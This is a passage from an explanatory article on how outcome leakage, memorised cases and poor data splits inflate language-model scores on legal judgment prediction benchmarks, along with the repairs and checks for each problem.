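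Three other models then read each rewrite 20 times and picked a winner each time. They agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time. Removing every leak would produce results like these, but the cases may also have been hard to predict because they had divided the judges, and the study didn't test a less neutral version for comparison. It reports that two of the models did slightly better than chance, but its margins of error of about one percentage point are calculated as if 10,000 answers were independent, when there were only 500 questions. With 500 independent answers, the margin would be about 4.4 points, too wide to rule out guessing.

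The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Two models that are each right 53% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on only about half the questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may tilt each question towards one side, or that similar training makes the models answer alike. Having a second model rewrite the same decisions would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers changed with the rewriter, the summaries would be at least partly responsible for the agreement.

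Telling the rewriter to make both sides equally strong is risky, because if a party has only one poor argument, the rewriter has to improve it. Models may be prone to this kind of error. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that most of the non-factual answers models gave about historical events left out or softened facts, or gave false balance, while few fully endorsed the false account. Answering questions about history differs from rewriting a judgment, so this finding is only a reason to check for similar errors in rewritten judgments.

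*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) measured neutral rewriting more directly, using Wikipedia edits. GPT-4 rewrote sentences that editors had also corrected for bias. It removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but it made many other changes and added more than it deleted. Crowdworkers still tended to rate its versions as more neutral than the editors'. Models asked to tell biased edits from neutral ones were at most 64% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. These are old models, but the results are a good reason not to accept a rewrite just because it sounds neutral or because a model says it is.

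A rewriter that is given the result can also leak it. Like the extractor, it should never receive the ruling or the analysis, although a passage like Ms Doyle's would still reveal the result. The prompt must not request the result either. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* includes a prompt for paraphrasing cases in plain language, with an instruction to convey "the facts, legal claims, and decisions" clearly. In a benchmark, that instruction would put the ruling in the input.

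Finally, rewriting can leave a style that marks one outcome. If a builder rewrites only the texts with leaks, and most of those are losses, smooth modern prose will predict a loss. Putta and colleagues had a related problem with the model-generated false legal claims in CaseFacts. These claims averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions such as "unless", which could have helped a model to spot them. A second rewrite cut the average to 108 characters and brought the style closer to that of the true claims. But only the false claims were rewritten a second time, which may have introduced new stylistic differences. It is safer to put every item through the same steps and then test whether a simple classifier based on word counts can still predict the outcome.

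### Dropping items

Dropping leaking items avoids the risks of editing them, and in a large test set it makes the results only slightly less precise. If Watson and colleagues had dropped every flagged claim, the margin of error for a model that is right 60% of the time would have grown from about 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

The bigger problem with discarding cases is that the remaining ones may not represent the original set. When the Stanford team removed invented facts, for example, it lost mostly positive cases. Benchmark builders should therefore report how many cases of each outcome and type they dropped, and describe the score as applying only to the remaining cases. If they also drop clean cases at random to restore the balance, they should say so, because the benchmark will no longer show how often each side wins.

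### Training a model to ignore the leak

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) changed the model instead of relying only on edits to the text. Their main training set had 3,551 cases with a violation and 3,549 without. In 2,608 of the cases without a violation, the Court had declared the application inadmissible, so it never examined the merits.

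The facts sections of inadmissible cases open with a stock sentence about the applicant and her lawyer, which other judgments put in an earlier section. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the cases without a violation and 17% of those with one. The first paragraph number averaged 1.8 in cases without a violation and 6.1 in those with one. A model could do well by recognising this difference in layout. Dropping the inadmissible cases would have solved this but left only 941 cases without a violation.

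To find misleading words, the team trained small decision trees to predict the result from single words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. An expert on the Court then separated the legally relevant words from the distractors. For this task she listed eight distractors, including "represented", "national" and "lawyer".

The team then used adversarial training. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from them. The team added further predictors that try to recover the distractors from the same numbers: which State was involved, how long the text was and which of the listed words it contained. The encoder learns to help the outcome predictor and hinder the others by minimising:

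outcome loss − (λ₁ × loss on distractor 1 + λ₂ × loss on distractor 2 + …)

A loss measures how badly a predictor does, and each λ sets how strongly training suppresses the corresponding distractor. The team removed the paragraph numbers directly from the text. The table's last column takes the paragraphs the model relied on most and gives the share that the expert had also marked as relevant. Choosing paragraphs at random would score 28.2%.

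| Version | Macro-F1 (out of 100) | Match with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 29.7% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% |
| Numbers removed and distractors suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% |

Suppressing the distractors hardly changed the score and made the model's focus slightly more like the expert's, although that comparison used only 25 test cases. When the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test set alone, the original model's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2. The model trained without the numbers did just as well as before, so the 30-point fall shows only how heavily the original model depended on the numbers.

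These small models are now mainly of historical interest, and the method doesn't clean a benchmark, because the distractors stay in the test set, where the next model can use them. Someone testing a commercial language model also usually can't retrain it this way. The search for distractors still gives a benchmark builder a list of words to consider masking, but the builder should review them in context. For another task, the expert classed "religious" as a distractor because the word alone doesn't indicate a legal rule, but masking it in a case about religious freedom would obscure the facts.

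### Choosing a repair and checking it

No study compares all these repairs on the same legal texts, so the following rules rest on the failures described above.

| Where the leak is | First choice | When to drop the item |
|---|---|---|
| A web header or database field | Delete it from every item | Rarely necessary |
| The name or number of the answer | Mask every form in every item | The case makes no sense without it |
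| A sentence that only states the ruling | Delete it | The document deals only with what followed the ruling |
| A finding or tone mixed with a fact | Rewrite every item with the same prompt | Reviewers can't agree on a faithful neutral version |
| The judge's selection of facts | None of these edits works | Dropping single items won't help, because every case has this problem |

When the extractor causes the leak, it is better to correct the extraction prompt and rerun it on every decision, as the Stanford team did, than to patch the affected outputs. Rerunning it on every decision also keeps the repaired items from differing in style from the rest.

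After each change, the builder should repeat the leakage tests and separately check whether the text still contains the facts. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives rewrites of Wikipedia sentences two scores, one for fixing the stated bias and another, from 1 to 5, for preserving the facts. With a single combined score, a rewrite that removed the facts along with the leak could still score well.

The builder has to check the rewrite for both added and omitted facts. Putta and colleagues tested whether the source supported each claim, using a model from a different family than the one that wrote the claims. It rejected 1,484 of 10,471 claims. This test doesn't catch omissions, so the builder should also list the facts in the original and look for each one in the rewrite. She should count each party's facts separately, as when testing the extractor.

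The rewriting prompt can prevent some omissions. The one in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) requires the model to keep all factual statements and qualifications and to stay within 15% of the original length. A program can check the length, although a text that loses many findings may need a looser limit. It also helps to run the rewriter on texts that need no repair, where any changed fact is an error. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) similarly tested its bias-removal tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples.

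A model may score lower after a repair because the leak is gone or because the repair also removed useful information. To tell which, the benchmark's builder can make a control copy, masking or deleting the same number of words of similar frequency that don't reveal the outcome. If the score falls just as far on the control copy, the editing itself probably caused the drop.

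## Checking whether the model already knows the case

Even if the facts of Ms Doyle's case no longer reveal the ruling, a language model can predict the outcome correctly because the decision was in its training data. Courts and tribunals publish their decisions online, appeal rulings repeat what the lower court decided, and law firms write about cases that may interest their clients. The model may match the facts to the decision without her name, since few cases involve missing stock, a faulty scanner and a dispute about who held a key.

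Early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that models had memorised cases from the European Court of Human Rights, especially widely discussed ones. The team switched to 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases, which reduced but did not eliminate the overlap with training data. Companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on, so researchers usually have to infer from a model's answers whether it has memorised a case.

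### Recognising a case from its citation

American judges often follow a citation with a short statement of the cited case's holding, or what the case decided. Each question in the CaseHOLD dataset hides that statement, and the model must pick it from five options. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones to test whether models relied on them. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

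In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated the test on ten models in October 2026 and added two versions. One removed only the cited case's citation, and the other showed the citation without the surrounding passage. A language model did the renaming for 500 items. Demir discarded 76 rewrites that changed too much of the passage and 18 in which the citation could not be located, leaving 406. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the models. Guessing would score 20%.

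| Model | Original | Fictitious names | Citation removed | Citation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge. The last column supports the first half. The 74.4% probably overstates what Gemini remembers, because a citation also shows the court, the year and often the kind of party, which can rule out some of the options.

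A model depends on the citation if its score falls when the citation is removed, but it can normally use the citation and still answer correctly without it. Gemini was right on 74.4% of items with only the citation and on 83.5% without it, so it was right both ways on at least 58% of items. Removing the citation from those items does not lower the score, even if the model uses it when it is there. Watson and colleagues ran into the same problem when they masked revealing phrases in facts that repeated the same information elsewhere.

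Renaming also doesn't stop a model from recognising the passage itself. The passages come from court opinions published before 2021, and Demir accepts that the models may have seen them in training. The test includes only rewrites that stayed close to the original.

In an outcome benchmark, it is a problem if the model already knows the case, because nobody forecasting Ms Doyle's case can know its result. Knowledge of cited precedents is different, since a lawyer may use that too. A builder could adapt the citation test by giving the model only the name and year of each case and asking who won. She should also run the test on cases decided after the model was trained, with the same mix of outcomes. If the model scores 70% on the old cases and 60% on the new ones, the 60% reflects guessing and hints in the names, and the extra 10 points suggest recall.

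### Finding the ruling in a model's reasoning

Researchers often test forecasting by asking a model about a past event as if it had not happened yet. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much of the model's stated reasoning depends on later information. They split the reasoning into single claims and find the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. They count a claim as leaked if that date falls after the supposed forecast.

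They then weight each claim by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To estimate it, they rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and average how much the prediction changes when a given claim is added. With φ for a claim's weight, and ℓ equal to 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other:

leaked share = sum of (|φ| × ℓ) / sum of |φ|

Suppose a forecast in Ms Doyle's case is based on her six years of service (weight 0.05), the three interviews (0.15) and the tribunal's finding that the investigation was reasonable (0.30). Only the tribunal's finding is leaked, so the leaked share of the total weight is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. If all three claims had equal weight, the share would be 33%.

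One of the paper's examples is *Hargress v. SSA*, in which Joyce Hargress appealed a denial of disability benefits. The researchers told the model Qwen3.5-35B to use only information from before 29 December 2017. It gave her no chance of winning and made five supporting claims, all of which described the court's ruling against her, so the leaked share was 100%. After a second pass removed those claims, the model relied on material from 2015 to 2017, such as the court's usual deference to the agency's judges, and gave her a 15% chance.

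The model probably remembered the ruling, but may have invented part of it. It dated the decision to 11 January 2018, while Zhang and colleagues give 27 February. The court usually deferred to the agency's judges, so a model could guess that the court had upheld the refusal. The measure counts an invented claim as leaked if its date is late enough. Such claims seem rare, though. On 827 questions about events after the models' training, which no model could remember, the leaked share was at most 0.6% without web search.

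More seriously, the measure covers only the reasons a model gives. A model may have memorized who won and still give plausible reasons based on precedent. The prompts for weighting legal claims also include the case name, so memorization can affect the prediction even when the prompt contains no claims. The 15% forecast for Hargress may therefore still partly reflect memorization. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked information but does not remove it from the model.

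This also weakens their finding that leakage hardly matters in law. On 100 legal cases, the model's self-review cut the leaked share from 11.7% to 5.6%, while its score barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.813. The score is 1 minus the squared error of the probability, so answering 50% every time would earn 0.75. The score may have barely changed because the predictions didn't depend on the leaked claims, or because they still relied on memorized results after the model dropped those claims from its explanation.

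### Memorised test items

A model can also memorise the benchmark itself. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues checked for this in SARA, a set of 376 tax-law problems. Each problem requires the model either to decide whether a statement follows from the statute and a set of facts or to calculate how much tax someone owes.

They used a multiple-choice quiz. A language model wrote four reworded versions of a SARA item, and the model being tested had to pick the original or answer "none of the above". The first round contained no originals, so it showed only which positions the model tended to avoid. The team then put the original in one of those positions and asked again. If *before* and *after* are the shares of answers choosing that position in the two rounds, then:

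contamination score = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the model chose a position 10% of the time before and 64% after, the score would be 0.60. The lowest estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models generally scored higher.

These scores don't measure the share of items a model has memorised, because a model might spot the original by noticing that it reads differently from the four machine-written paraphrases. Newer models may be better at noticing the difference. A second quiz built from unpublished problems in the same style would show how much this matters. A model may also recognise a question without remembering the answer.

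The team therefore built a synthetic set, SARA+, by changing numbers in the cases, the statute or both, and used a program to recalculate the answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on yes-or-no questions that require a calculation.

| Model | Lowest contamination score | Original | New case numbers | New statute numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
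| GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflated the original scores. The table broadly fits that conclusion, because the models with high contamination scores lost accuracy and the two with low scores did not.

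But the new scores are suspiciously similar. Nine of the twelve models had scored at least 95% on the original questions, and all nine scored between 83% and 86% after either change alone. It would be odd for nine models to have memorised the same share of the answers. A fault in the new items could also explain the pattern. The answer key comes from a program that encodes the statute, and the team checked the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. If the program and the text disagree on an item, a model that reads the text correctly will be marked wrong.

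The same nine models scored between 87% and 98% when they only translated each case into code and the program did the reasoning. The paper takes this as evidence that the program reasons more reliably. That may be true, but a mismatch between the program and the text would produce the same result. Someone should check for a mismatch by reading the items that all nine models got wrong.

### Fresh decisions

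There are four main ways to keep a model from answering from memory, and each has a gap.

| Remedy | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use decisions from after the model's cutoff | Recall of the decision | Newer models have read it, and web search can find it |
| Change names, places and dates | Recall from those details | The story or wording may still identify the case |
| Invent cases | Recall of a real result | Someone has to supply the right answer |
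| Keep the test set private | Memorising the benchmark | The court's decision is still public |

Testing a model on decisions published after its cutoff, the date its training data ends, protects against recall, but a newer model may have trained on those decisions. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tested whether models could predict if clinical cancer trials would finish or stop early, used trials whose status became final from December 2025 onwards to test GPT-5.5. Claude had a later cutoff, so only trials whose status became final from July 2026 onwards were new to it. That left 43 trials, 9 of which had stopped early. Claude's AUC on them was 0.824, with a margin of error from 0.688 to 0.935, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

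Legal benchmarks have the same problem. Ovcharov compared decisions from 2023 or earlier with decisions from 2025 onwards, but only two of the nine models had published training cutoffs early enough for every 2025 decision to be new to them.

The decision date may also be too late a boundary. In the cancer study, 27 trials in the later group had finished collecting their main data before 2024, so news about them could have appeared long before their status became final. Similarly, a tribunal may announce its ruling months before it publishes the reasons. The builder should use the earliest date anyone could have reported the result.

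A model can score lower on fresh cases because it doesn't know the new law they depend on, so a lower score doesn't prove that it remembered the old cases. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), models answered 115 statutory questions that depended on law from after the models' cutoffs. Without access to the new law, ChatGPT 5.1 scored about 0.2 out of 1 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the statute. Models that could look up the current statutes scored between 0.78 and 0.88. A benchmark of recent cases should therefore supply any new law that the court applied.

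Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps separate recall from other changes. Ovcharov found that all nine models were less accurate on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The two that could not have seen any 2025 decision lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, which is within the range of the other seven. If memory had helped much, their losses should have been larger than the others'. Ovcharov suggests that the decisions themselves had changed. However, most of these tasks asked about the type of court or document, so it is still unclear how much models remember about who won.

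Average accuracy can also hide recall of famous cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found no sudden loss of accuracy at the training cutoff in forecasts for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But for all four Claude models tested, heavily traded events were at least as easy to predict as obscure ones before the cutoff, and harder after it. A legal benchmark could compare famous and obscure cases in the same way, measuring fame by how often other documents mention each case.

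Web search can leak the outcome even when a case was decided after the model's training. On the 827 questions about events after the models' training, Zhang and colleagues let the models search for pages dated before the forecast. The leaked share rose from below 1% to between 16.7% and 18.5%, because some pages had unreliable dates and others had been updated later. Checking the date of each claim cut it to between 2.7% and 4.2%. Turning search off and giving every model the same saved documents is safer.

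### Changed names, invented cases and private tests

Changing names is easy, but it looks less effective than it used to. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, found that even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised Swiss court decisions, although they often identified people in anonymised Wikipedia text. This is weak reassurance now, because those models are old and a model can remember how an unusual dispute ended without being able to name anyone in it. For example, the case of the lift engineer who freed two people from a stuck lift would be recognisable even with the names changed.

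Disguising the story requires changing more of the facts, which may change the right answer. Moving a dismissal date by six months, for example, may put the claim past its filing deadline. SARA+ avoids this problem because its answers are tax bills, which a program can recalculate when the facts change. No program can decide whether a dismissal was fair, so lawyers would have to agree on the answers to invented employment cases, and the benchmark would then measure agreement with those lawyers instead of with a court. Invented cases also cannot be assumed to be new to a model once they are published, and SARA+ is already online.

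*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes ways to protect test items, including encrypting them, restricting access and rotating the questions. These measures work better for invented problems than for real cases, because a benchmark builder can hide her summary of Ms Doyle's facts but the tribunal's decision stays online. Keeping a test private also stops outsiders from checking the facts for leaks, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to the company that runs it.

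For real cases, the strongest option is still to record predictions while the cases are pending. A benchmark builder who can't wait for the decisions could keep a large set of older cases, add a small batch of new ones every few months, and score the two groups separately. She should also save the exact model version and the date of each test, since a later version may have been trained on the decisions.

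### The same party or dispute on both sides of the split

Even a model with no prior knowledge of a case can learn about it from the benchmark if researchers train it on some of the cases and test it on others that involve the same people or dispute. Suppose Ms Doyle's employer has fought 20 tribunal cases and lost 16. If a random split puts 15 of these cases in the training set, the model can learn to predict a loss for that employer whatever the facts. Judges with unusual records cause the same problem. Splitting the stages of one dispute between the two sets is worse, because a judgment on Ms Doyle's compensation in the training set would reveal the result of her earlier hearing, which the model is tested on.

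A group split prevents this by keeping all cases that share a party, judge or dispute together, in either the training data or the test data. Spangher and colleagues compared ordinary splits with stricter ones in several parts of their data. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) disappeared under the stricter split.

| What the stricter test separated | AUC before | AUC after | Advantage lost |
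|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioners in one tribunal domain | 0.759 | 0.625 | 52% |
| Remand rounds in another domain | 0.825 | 0.686 | 43% |
| Files of comments on proposed regulations | 0.893 | 0.602 | 74% |

Spangher and colleagues attribute the first drop to memorised petitioners, the parties who brought the cases. The second domain had a leak between remand rounds. In a remand, a higher body sends a case back and the tribunal decides it again. Such a leak can arise if the test set contains an earlier round and the training set contains a later one that describes what happened in it.

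The public comments, though not court cases, show most clearly what such a model learns. In 63% of the files with several comments, every comment had the same outcome, so a model could score well by recognising the proposed regulation. Within a single file, predictions of which comments had succeeded were no better than guessing (a score of 0.498).

Whether a party's record should count as a leak depends on the benchmark's purpose. A lawyer preparing for a hearing may reasonably consider how often the employer has lost before. A forecasting benchmark can allow this if it uses only earlier rulings, as the US civil litigation study did. But the score then applies to parties whose earlier cases were in the training data. Measuring how the model performs on new employers requires the group split.

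Data split by date still needs to be split by group, because the same employer can appear before and after the dividing date. Splitting by date also means that changes over time can affect the results. When Spangher and colleagues trained on early court cases and tested on later ones, the AUCs in three areas were 0.750, 0.722 and 0.700. They attribute the one drop they found to a real change in the courts, where the share of cases won by plaintiffs had fallen from 22% to 10% since the 1980s.

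A builder usually can't separate parties, judges and disputes at once. Because each judge hears cases against many employers and each employer appears before many judges, linking all cases that share a name could put most of the dataset into a single group. It is better to keep each dispute together in every split, then run one test that separates parties and another that separates judges.

Splitting by judgment, as Watson and colleagues did, is a good start because it keeps claims with the same facts together. But two judgments in one dispute, or two cases against one employer, can still end up on opposite sides of the split. Any solved examples in a prompt should be kept separate from the test case in the same way. If a program picks the most similar past cases as examples for Ms Doyle's claim, it may well pick another judgment from her own dispute.
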